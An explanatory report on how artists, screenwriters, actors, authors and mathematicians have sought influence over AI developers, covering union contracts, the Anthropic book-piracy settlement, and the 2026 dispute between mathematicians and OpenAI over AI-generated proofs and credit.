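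Artists have a chance to influence a tool if they test it early in its development, and the Sora programme involved them at an earlier stage than the comedians' workshops did. If testers are free to publish, outsiders can hear from those whose advice the company rejected. A developer may have good reasons to keep a product secret before release, but an agreement could let testers speak freely afterwards.

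The most direct evidence of testers' influence is the record of changes. A company could publish what testers asked for, what it did about each request and why it refused any. Refusals would not count against the company if its reasons were good. If the only changes were small adjustments to the interface, the record would show that testers had influence, but not over anything that mattered much to the company.

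Even a good record would not have given the artists a say in whether Sora existed. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora to use its staff and computing power elsewhere, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the service that other software relied on. Artists who had built a working method around Sora had to find another tool.

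Open-source tools offer some protection against this and can let artists alter them. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns, 2026) describes Latent Terrain, a free toolkit for musicians. It works with AI models that compress sounds into a kind of map and can turn any point on the map back into sound. The toolkit lays this map out flat, so a musician can move a pen across it and hear the sound change. Four artists used it to make, among other things, a virtual gallery of sounds from Beijing's old courtyard lanes and a system for live performance. Unlike the Sora testers, they controlled what they built, but the toolkit runs inside a visual programming language for music that many artists would first have to learn.

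### Small samples and missing comparisons

These studies are good for finding problems but poor for measuring how common they are. Six of the twenty comedians called the chatbots' writing bland or generic. Even if the twenty had been a random sample and had all answered the same question, the true share among comedians could have been anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the sample was not random and the comments came from group discussion. The Persian Gulf project had only three artists, too few for percentages to be meaningful.

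The participants were also people willing to try AI. Mirowski and colleagues deliberately chose comedians who already used it, and acknowledge that this probably made the ratings more favourable. People outside the workshops could be much harsher, and one participant had lost friends over an AI show. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) examines queer artists' responses to generative AI, including refusal, and concludes that their objections do not come from a poor understanding of the technology. These artists see making art as partly a way of relating to other people, in contrast to producing a commodity for someone else's profit. The view that nobody should build a tool is of little use in a workshop on improving it, but it is directly relevant to the question of what AI is for.

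Opinions can also change after a workshop ends. For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. As a group, the painters moved from resistance to practical use, often under pressure from their peers, and then to a more reflective view of AI and their own work. Their worries about copyright and creative labour grew over the same period. A three-hour session would have caught only one of these stages. But long studies lose participants, and only 13 of the 17 painters completed the last two years. The pay was low, at 40 yuan a year for a questionnaire and an interview of up to an hour.

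The most important gap is the lack of a comparison between working with artists and the other ways developers can learn what artists want, such as records of which results millions of users keep, edit or abandon. From such records, developers might have learned without a workshop that the comedians' chatbots were bland. They would have been much less likely to learn why a squiggle on a carpet offended a curator, and the records contain nothing from artists who refuse to use the product. To find out how much artists add, two teams could each develop a tool from the same model with the same budget, one working with artists throughout and the other relying on usage records. Other artists, including some who had declined to help, could then try both tools without knowing which was which.

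## Screenwriters' contracts and authors' lawsuits

The artists who opened Sora to the public could embarrass OpenAI but could not make it change anything. Other creative workers have won binding terms. American screenwriters and actors did so by striking against the film studios, and a group of authors did so by suing Anthropic, but neither group gained a say in how a lab builds its models.

### What the strikes of 2023 won

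The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, struck for 148 days in 2023, according to the Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations. The WGA bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the major studios. Their new contract covered four AI issues: credit, compulsory use, disclosure and training.

The two sides agreed that a machine is not a writer and that text from a generative AI system cannot count as source material. This rule protects screenwriters' credit, which affects how much they earn. Without it, a studio could have had a chatbot produce a bad first draft, hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate for a rewrite, and then treated the chatbot's draft as the original story. The writer would have lost part of the credit and some of the later payments that depend on it. Few AI developers know enough about how Hollywood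 pays people to see this danger.

The contract also stops studios from requiring writers to use AI, but writers may choose to use it with the studio's consent. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from an AI system. The two sides could not agree about using scripts to train AI, so the guild reserved the right to argue that this breaks the contract or the law.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for about four months in the same year and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. A producer must get the performer's consent, give a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do, and pay for its use. An actor who agrees to a scan for one film has therefore not agreed to appear in the sequel. Members approved the contract by 78.33% to 21.67% on a turnout of 38.15% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). Only about three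 in ten eligible members voted for it, so even a union that can negotiate binding rules may have a fairly weak mandate.

### What the studios conceded in 2026

When the writers renewed their contract in 2026, they kept their 2023 protections and gained a clause on AI training (WGA, 2026). A studio must notify the guild if it sells another company a licence to train AI on writers' scripts. If the guild asks, the studio must meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The guild cannot block a licence or insist on a share of the fee.

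The clause has other gaps. It applies only to paid licences, to buyers outside the studio's own corporate group, and to AI systems that are commercially available to the public. The contract covers Amazon Studios, and Amazon also develops AI models. If the studio gave its scripts to Amazon's own AI developers, it would not have to tell the guild. The clause also doesn't apply when a lab copies scripts from the internet without a licence.

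The agreement prints only the guild's successful proposals, with their original numbers, so it does not show what else the writers asked for on AI. Their main concern was health insurance. In its summary of the deal, the WGA projects at least $321 million in extra contributions to its health fund over the life of the contract. A union has limited leverage, and using it to improve health care leaves less for negotiating over AI. The studios also got a four-year term instead of the usual three, which fixes the AI clauses until May 2030. Until then, the guild can call a meeting every six months about how studios use AI, but the studios only have to discuss it. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, the WGA announced.

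The actors obtained a stronger clause. It covers synthetic performers, which are characters that AI generates without copying a particular actor. A producer who wants to use one must show that it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. If the producer and the union cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than what a human would have earned for the part. This makes the rule much harder to ignore, because if damages stopped at an actor's wage, a producer could break the rule and pay no more than it would have cost to obey it.

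The contract does not define "significant additional value", so arbitrators will probably have to. RedShark News reports that the union's leaders expect the clause to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. They may be right, but a producer could argue that a large saving is a kind of value. Members approved the contract with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily.

SAG-AFTRA announced that its 2025 contract for commercials already barred anyone from using performers' data to train AI without their consent. In a message to members, the union called these the first restrictions on using performers' work to train AI models. The contract shows that an industry can accept such a rule, though advertising is a much smaller source of training data than the internet.

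Writers and actors therefore share the decision about how a studio uses AI, because they can refuse certain things and enforce the refusal. Writers are only informed and consulted about the sale of scripts for training. Neither union has a contract with the labs. OpenAI can train a model to write dialogue without speaking to the guild, and a producer that has not signed the guild's contract can use that model however it likes.

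The unions' power also depends on the studios needing their members, because a strike works by stopping production. If AI becomes good enough to write and perform a series that audiences want to watch, a strike will cost the studios less. The best time for a union to win lasting rules is therefore before the technology works well, which is roughly when the writers won theirs in 2023.

### Why the authors went to court

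Novelists and illustrators mostly work for themselves, and American competition law generally forbids independent businesses to bargain over prices together. Many of them started with open letters. In July 2023 the Authors Guild, an American association of writers, published a letter from thousands of authors asking AI companies to get permission before using their books and to pay for past and future use. In October 2024 more than 10,000 musicians, actors, writers and others signed a statement that called training AI on unlicensed work a major and unjust threat to their livelihoods. These letters showed how common the objection was, but the companies could ignore them.

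In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic over how it had obtained and used their books. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, the company had downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021 and at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. It knew that both collections were pirated. It later bought and scanned printed books too.

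Anthropic relied on fair use, a doctrine of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. The copier has a better case if the copying is transformative, meaning that its purpose is very different from that of the original.

Judge William Alsup gave a separate answer for each thing Anthropic had done, as his own summary in Sookman (2025) shows:

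- Using the books to train Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use.
- Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because the company replaced each paper copy with a digital one and did not pass copies on.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not fair use.

Anthropic had kept the pirated files even after deciding never to train on them again, and Alsup found that they took the place of copies it could have bought. The law firm Sher Tremonte explains in *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) that he did not decide whether a company may pirate a book, use it only for training and then delete it. In a passage that ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) reproduces, he strongly suggested that this is not allowed, but added that he did not need to rule on the point.

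Anthropic had won on training, the question that mattered most to the industry, but still faced a trial over the pirated library. American law lets a court award from $750 per work up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of actual loss. For the 482,460 works eventually in the case, the total could range from about $362 million to about $72 billion. A jury was very unlikely to award the maximum, but even a small chance of such a sum was a strong reason to settle.

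### What the settlement paid for

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 a work. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.6 million, which left more for the claimants. The novelist Courtney Milan worked out the payment per book, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) published her figures:

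| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Expenses, administration and awards to the three plaintiffs | −$20,900,197 |
| Left for rights holders | $1,377,538,692 |
| Divided by 440,490 claimed works | about $3,127 a work |
| Author's half under the default split with the publisher | about $1,564 |

Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026) reports that the first payments arrived in late November 2026, at about 70% of each award, or some $2,200 a work before any split. Authors whose publishing rights have returned to them keep the whole sum. Many others resented sharing it. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement and stands to receive about $21 million. Educational books have no default split, and Gary (2026), in *Accord Anthropic*, reports complaints from textbook authors that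 some publishers were claiming 85% to 95%. Nobody has yet examined these claims, so the contracts may entitle the publishers to that much, but authors with small sums at stake can hardly afford a lawyer to find out.

Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files from pirate libraries, but the number of works that qualified for the settlement was only about 7% of that. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that many files were duplicates, and that a book needed a standard book number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Foreign editions often had neither. Writers whose publishers had never registered their books got nothing, although they kept the right to sue.

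The settlement puts few limits on how Anthropic trains future models. The company must destroy the pirated files, and it gets no permission to use pirated books again. Authors gave up claims over past copying for training, but they can still sue over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards and over its models' outputs. Some objectors wanted more, including a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Claude's answers, the deletion of existing models and an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies it could provide.

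Destroying the files may not have affected any product. According to the court order, Anthropic said that neither pirate collection was in the training data for its commercially released models, but Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) says the books were used to train Claude. The case ended without a trial, so no jury tested the company's statement. Even if it is false, deleting the files did not change the models' weights.

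Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic can still buy a book, scan it and train on it without asking the author. At an assumed $15 a copy, buying all 482,460 works would cost about $7.2 million, excluding scanning, or roughly a two-hundredth of the settlement. The Authors Guild hopes that the case will encourage licensing, because AI companies now know that piracy is expensive. But buying copies is a cheap, lawful alternative, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales.

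Anthropic can also absorb a $1.5 billion payment more easily than it might seem, since that is about 1.6% of the $93.5 billion the company raised when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The lawsuit changed how labs think about where they get their copies of training data, but it gave authors no influence over what a lab trains on or what the resulting model is for.

Other claimants may obtain more. Rights holders withdrew 1,802 works from the settlement by the deadline, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have brought their own cases. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* lists further claims from music publishers, Canadian authors and news organisations, which Anthropic says it will vigorously defend against. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* points out that the settlement sets no precedent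 that binds other courts, so it cannot decide these cases.

### The labs' case for fair use

The labs argue that copyright protects an author's particular expression, not facts, ideas or style, and that anyone may learn from a book they have bought. They say training is meant to capture general patterns in language, and that they do not sell the books or show them to customers. Alsup, quoted by Mondaq, compared the process to the education of "any reader aspiring to be a writer". The authors had not complained that Claude gave users copies of their work. In a well-known precedent, an American appeals court decided in 2015 that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable.

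The labs also argue that licensing is impractical because the owners of billions of web pages are often impossible to identify. If every developer had to buy licences, only the richest might be able to build a large model, and a rule meant to protect artists would then concentrate AI development further. Critics of the large labs should take this argument seriously, because universities and small companies that publish open models also depend on fair use.

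The comparison with a human reader is weakest on scale. Someone who reads a thousand thrillers may write one a year, whereas a model can produce thousands in a day. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. But he thought training without permission would often be illegal, since large numbers of machine-written books could reduce the sales of books written by people. The two judges agreed that training is transformative, so they disagreed mostly about how far AI books will replace human ones, a factual question that sales figures may eventually answer.

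Even if courts rejected the fair use defence entirely, each author would gain only a veto over their own work. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or one part in 77 million of a training set of ten trillion tokens, so a lab would hardly notice its absence. At that length, all 482,460 works in the settlement would make up about 0.6% of the set. Well-edited prose is probably worth more to a developer than its share of the tokens suggests, so half a million books could give creators bargaining power that a single book does not. Creators who want to influence the labs therefore need an organisation.

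### The Creators Coalition on AI

The filmmakers Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang founded the Creators Coalition on AI with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and announced it in December 2025. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* lists its four aims: consent and fair pay for training data, job protection, safeguards against deepfakes and other misuse, and a central place for human creativity. Its supporters include Cate Blanchett, Natalie Portman, Guillermo del Toro and Paul McCartney. Many thousands of others had signed up within about a month.

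In a conversation with Gordon-Levitt, published as HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*, Kwan argues that unions that bargain only with studios will miss the larger problem, because technology companies set the terms for both. He fears these companies will do to film what Uber did to taxis, offering attractive prices at first and worse terms for workers once the competition has gone. He wants writers, crews, agents, studio executives and online creators to set common terms, then defend them through lawsuits, state laws and public pressure. He also hopes to work with teachers, doctors and truck drivers who face similar changes.

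This plan addresses the gap in the Hollywood contracts. Studios own most of the films and scripts that a lab might want, so a united industry could withhold a great deal. Gordon-Levitt is right that generative AI would produce nothing without the work of human creators, but this gives creators leverage only if they can withhold their work, and under Alsup's ruling a lab can train on any book it buys. Studios and writers also have different interests in licensing. The 2026 writers' contract lets a studio keep the entire fee, and publishers took half of many authors' settlement money. A coalition that includes both sides would have to agree on how to share the proceeds before it could bargain effectively with a lab.

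By October 2026, the coalition was gathering data, providing resources and organising discussions about AI in film, television and online video, as Andrea Bartz wrote in the Los Angeles Times. There is no public sign that a lab or studio has agreed to any of its four aims, but the campaign has run for less than a year, which is a short time for such an effort. The Norwegian metalworkers' union took about five years to get from its first research project to the national agreement of 1975, even though it started with members, dues and the right to negotiate.

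Creators also disagree about AI itself. Kwan wants the industry to slow down and get the technology right, though he accepts that it has benefits and points out that filmmakers have used forms of AI since *The Lord of the Rings*. Gordon-Levitt would rather move fast in a better direction than slow down. Bartz urges people to support proudly anti-AI books and films and to use chatbots as little as possible. By contrast, a reader of Writer Beware wrote that a relative with several scholarly books in the settlement was happy for Claude to use them in its answers, and happy to receive the money.

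A consent rule could suit all these people, since each could license their work or refuse. The 2023 writers' contract has a similar compromise, under which studios cannot force writers to use AI, but writers who want to use it can ask. Whether a company should build a video generator at all is much harder to compromise on, because once the company releases it, everyone in the industry has to compete with it.

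## The mathematicians' dispute with OpenAI in 2026

Screenwriters and authors bargained mainly over pay, credit and consent. Research mathematicians rarely earn money from a theorem, and their main complaint in 2026 was that AI companies misunderstood what mathematics is for. Within weeks, OpenAI was consulting some of the field's most eminent people. The mathematicians' experience shows how much influence practitioners can get when a lab has good reason to want their respect.

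### The Leiden Declaration and ten disputed results

In June, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which made recommendations to governments, companies and researchers. The declaration had more than 130 signatories on its first day and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Its central point, quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, is that mathematicians can choose whether and how to use AI and have a responsibility to keep their discipline flourishing.

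In August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten research problems for about $2,000 in tokens. The company expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people who worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including the Leiden signatories, as Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* reported.

Specialists spent the next few days reading the paper, which ran to nearly 250 pages. They found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly, according to Scientific American. OpenAI had said in its press release that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. No automatic check would have found the problem. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, checks that each step follows from the earlier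 ones but doesn't check who thought of it first.

### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes?

The next dispute concerned one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure (divided by the density), *ν* its viscosity, or internal friction, and *f* any outside force on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution to this problem since 2000. If *ν* is zero, the fluid has no friction and the formula gives the Euler equations, which mathematicians study as a step towards solving the full problem.

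On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the problem. More than 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*. OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version. The 166-page paper included little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide (Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*).

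Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on a related problem as a private project. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) gives Buckmaster's account. On 15 August the pair obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, and a week later verified it in Lean. On 3 September they heard rumours that Anthropic had solved a major problem. Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the work was personal and had nothing to do with Anthropic. Three days later OpenAI told him that it had a blow-up for Navier–Stokes, also with a smooth outside force. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else taking this approach, which built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

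Buckmaster and Alpöge had uploaded all their drafts to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. According to the Russian news site The Insider, Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually acknowledged that it had started work on the problem after hearing of the pair's success. OpenAI said it had not consulted their data to get its result. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing it of theft.

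Mediafax's *OpenAI formează un grup consultativ pentru matematică* reports that, after an internal inquiry, OpenAI said its system had no access to Buckmaster's private data and the two projects differed significantly. It also says that OpenAI's proof needs no outside force, which contradicts the other accounts.

Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, calls the credit for the solution "murky", and it may stay that way. Buckmaster cannot search a model's weights for an idea the way authors could search for their titles in the pirate libraries that Anthropic had downloaded. Only OpenAI has the training records, and it investigated itself. Even without access to the drafts, the company could have benefited from the rumour alone, because someone who hears that a problem has just become solvable knows where to direct 130 billion tokens.

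### The medallists' argument

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) includes the text with 25 names, though some press reports gave the number as 24 or 27. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

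The medallists' argument has six steps:

1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding, which includes ideas and methods that people can teach and use again.
2. Famous problems became a measure of progress because people could rarely solve one without finding new ideas.
3. AI companies now use these problems as a benchmark for their models.
4. A model can produce a correct proof that nobody understands, so a solved problem no longer shows that anyone has learned something.
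5. A race to solve more problems can therefore damage understanding. Companies announce proofs too fast for anyone to explain them properly or credit earlier work, and students may lose problems they would have learned from.
6. The scores do not reveal this damage, because they rise whether or not anybody has understood the proofs. It takes people who practise mathematics to notice.

The sixth step, which the medallists only imply, gives practitioners a claim to a say in what AI is for as well as how a tool works. A typesetter working at a mock-up could find faults in a page make-up tool, whereas the medallists were saying that the labs had chosen the wrong target. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compared getting a proof from a machine, rather than finding one, to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

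The evidence for the fourth step is good, since OpenAI's results include proofs that its staff do not fully understand. The fifth step is mostly a prediction. The declaration gives no figures on students leaving the field or ideas going to waste, and next year someone may explain a proof that nobody understands today. One test would be to count, in a few years, how many AI proofs from 2026 a person has clearly explained and how many later papers use their methods.

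### Three replies

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. For example, the proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, covers thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks AI proofs will extend this practice and may force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

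Nguyen also compares mathematics with finding longitude at sea, once a major scientific challenge that satellites have made trivial. The comparison works for an engineer who, like a navigator, needs only a correct answer, but it works less well for the medallists, who say the bare answer was never their main aim.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames mathematicians for part of the problem. Universities hire based on publication lists, and journals compete for results. He thinks it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This is a serious objection to the sixth step, because the insiders used a similar measure and were slow to correct it. But a department that counted papers could at least assume that each paper had an author who understood it.

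Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge and the Collège de France, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that taking differences *n* times for the *n*th powers always gives the constant *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He never proved the theorem, but when he later studied these sequences, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself.

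The story supports the medallists' view that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail. Gowers objects to their first step, the claim that mathematicians share one goal. Some mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. Gowers thinks the field has benefited from both, and did not want to imply that he and many of his colleagues had the wrong temperament. His objection weakens the medallists' claim, though a problem-solver also loses something when a machine solves the problem first.

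Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of others, but had never paid him. Four days after his post, he was listed as a member of a group that would advise the company.

### How the advisory group works

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead and invited the other members to join, according to the group's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group, known as AGMAI, has nine members, all from universities and institutes in western Europe or the United States. OpenAI therefore influenced the membership by choosing whom to approach first, although it did not choose all nine. Mathematicians in general had no vote on who would speak for them.

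Some press reports named only one member, Camillo De Lellis, as a signatory of the medallists' declaration. He was not among the original 25 signatories, though he may have signed later, when the declaration was open to everyone. Another member, Martin Hairer, was an original signatory, as El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reported. The group also included Gowers, a medallist who had publicly explained why he would not sign.

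Hairer (2026) describes the group's terms in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. Members receive no pay, and nobody else takes part in their conversations. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical, legal and press support. Apart from confidentiality requirements, members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public or whom they can consult. The group publishes its recommendations and offers them to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics.

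AGMAI states that it has no decision-making power at any company. According to Rai, OpenAI also ruled out in advance any advice from the group on how fast the company should advance its internal mathematical research. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the pace of AI development. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that they believed their field let them see the danger clearly and independently of the companies. Tao supported the letter but could not sign because he had worked with the AI industry. Excluding people with such ties protects a group's independence, but it also leaves out some of the people who know the models best.

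Hairer expected the labs to use the group for publicity and knew they could ignore its advice. He joined because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor standards if they refused to advise a company that asked how to improve. A refusal would also have let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. Jerome Buzzi replied that if the companies had wanted to meet academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to help, and that mathematicians might do better to organise themselves.

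### What the group asked for and what OpenAI did

Just before the advisory group began work, OpenAI announced that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The pace surprised the company's own mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had not published the proofs, and the group asked mathematicians how the company should release them. It received more than 600 replies.

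AGMAI published its first recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. A "clear plurality" of those who replied supported them, which could mean less than half. AGMAI began by asking AI labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. This request came very close to the subject OpenAI had excluded, because a lab that complied would have to halt such work until it released the model. The terms allowed members to give unsolicited advice, and they did so immediately.

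When a mathematician fully understood a result, the group wanted the paper posted, submitted to a journal and presented in talks, as usual. Most of its advice concerned proofs that nobody yet understood. It said that a lab releasing such proofs should help pay for the work of understanding them, but should not direct that work.

One week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is a major question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a 1940s problem about operator algebras. The company said the group's recommendations had informed the release, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

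| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Published results from an unreleased model and said it would keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and kept earlier versions public |
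| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost | Gave estimates of computing use, and reasoning summaries for 10 of the 372 groups, but no prompts or model name |
| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | Did so for about 42% of the main results and promised more |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Said it had posed about 4,000 problems and gave statistics on attempts |
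| Pay for human understanding through existing nonprofit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, then gave $5 million through the Simons Foundation |

OpenAI made concessions on record-keeping, formal proofs and money, but not on the group's opening request. It also withheld some details it could easily have published. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of the results came from one fixed procedure, so a description of the prompts could have been short. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists the omissions but gives no reason for them. OpenAI may regard its prompts as a trade secret, or may not have had time to change its plans in a week.

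It is hard to say how much difference the group's advice made. OpenAI had published a Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof before the group existed, so it would probably have formalised some of the new results anyway. The best evidence of the group's influence is that the money went to the kind of institution it had recommended.

The manuscripts still needed outside scrutiny after their release. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Those 17 are about 2.4% of the total. If the 42% applies to one main result in each group, about 216 main results still had no Lean proof, and readers would have to find any errors in those themselves.

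### A boycott, a fund and a summit

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which mathematicians had launched in September, objected that nobody in the field had asked for this work and that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's central request (AHM, 2026). It called the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

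A boycott gives mathematicians less leverage than a strike gave screenwriters, because OpenAI's model has already produced hundreds of proofs, nearly all with one agent and one prompt. The company needs mathematicians mainly to check, explain and build on the results, and to persuade others that the results matter. If enough mathematicians refused, OpenAI would have many proofs that few people understood. But anyone could read the proof files without working for OpenAI, and a boycott would also delay the human understanding that the association wants to protect.

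On 15 October the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds mathematics and basic science, announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians deal with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million. Anthropic's share includes computing power and access to its Claude models as well as money, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The foundation manages the programme and decides who receives the money, partly through an open call for proposals. This lets people outside the labs decide how to study AI-generated mathematics, but not what the labs produce next.

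On average, each result took the model about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If a specialist needed a month to understand each of the 372 groups, the work would take 31 years. At an assumed $150,000 a year, that would cost roughly $4.7 million, close to OpenAI's contribution. The contribution therefore seems reasonable for one release, though a month is a guess and the hardest proofs would take far longer. OpenAI spent about that much every half hour in the third quarter of 2026, so it could easily produce more proofs than this programme could help people to understand.

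On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) took a different position from the AHM. It recommended lasting partnerships with industry and government, guided by mathematicians, and ways to contribute to the field without using AI.

Much of the report deals with the problem Doğan raised. It asks universities to stop giving most credit to whoever proves a result first, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. It says committees should also reward clear explanations, new questions and work on shared libraries of formal proofs, and departments could let job applicants leave out their future research plans.

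Mathematicians have a power here that the advisory group lacks, because they decide whom to hire and which work to honour. If they attach less prestige to being first, proving a famous theorem may also bring a lab less publicity. But universities would have to change decades-old habits, and according to the report, the new forms of assessment may mean extra work for staff.

### Whom the mathematicians can speak for

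The medallists described their dispute as part of a wider problem for scientific and creative professions. Their central idea also applies to illustration. A company that judges an image generator by how often users prefer its pictures may improve its score while losing something illustrators value. The problem could be worse there, because a preference vote establishes only that somebody liked a picture, whereas mathematicians can at least use Lean to check that a proof is correct.

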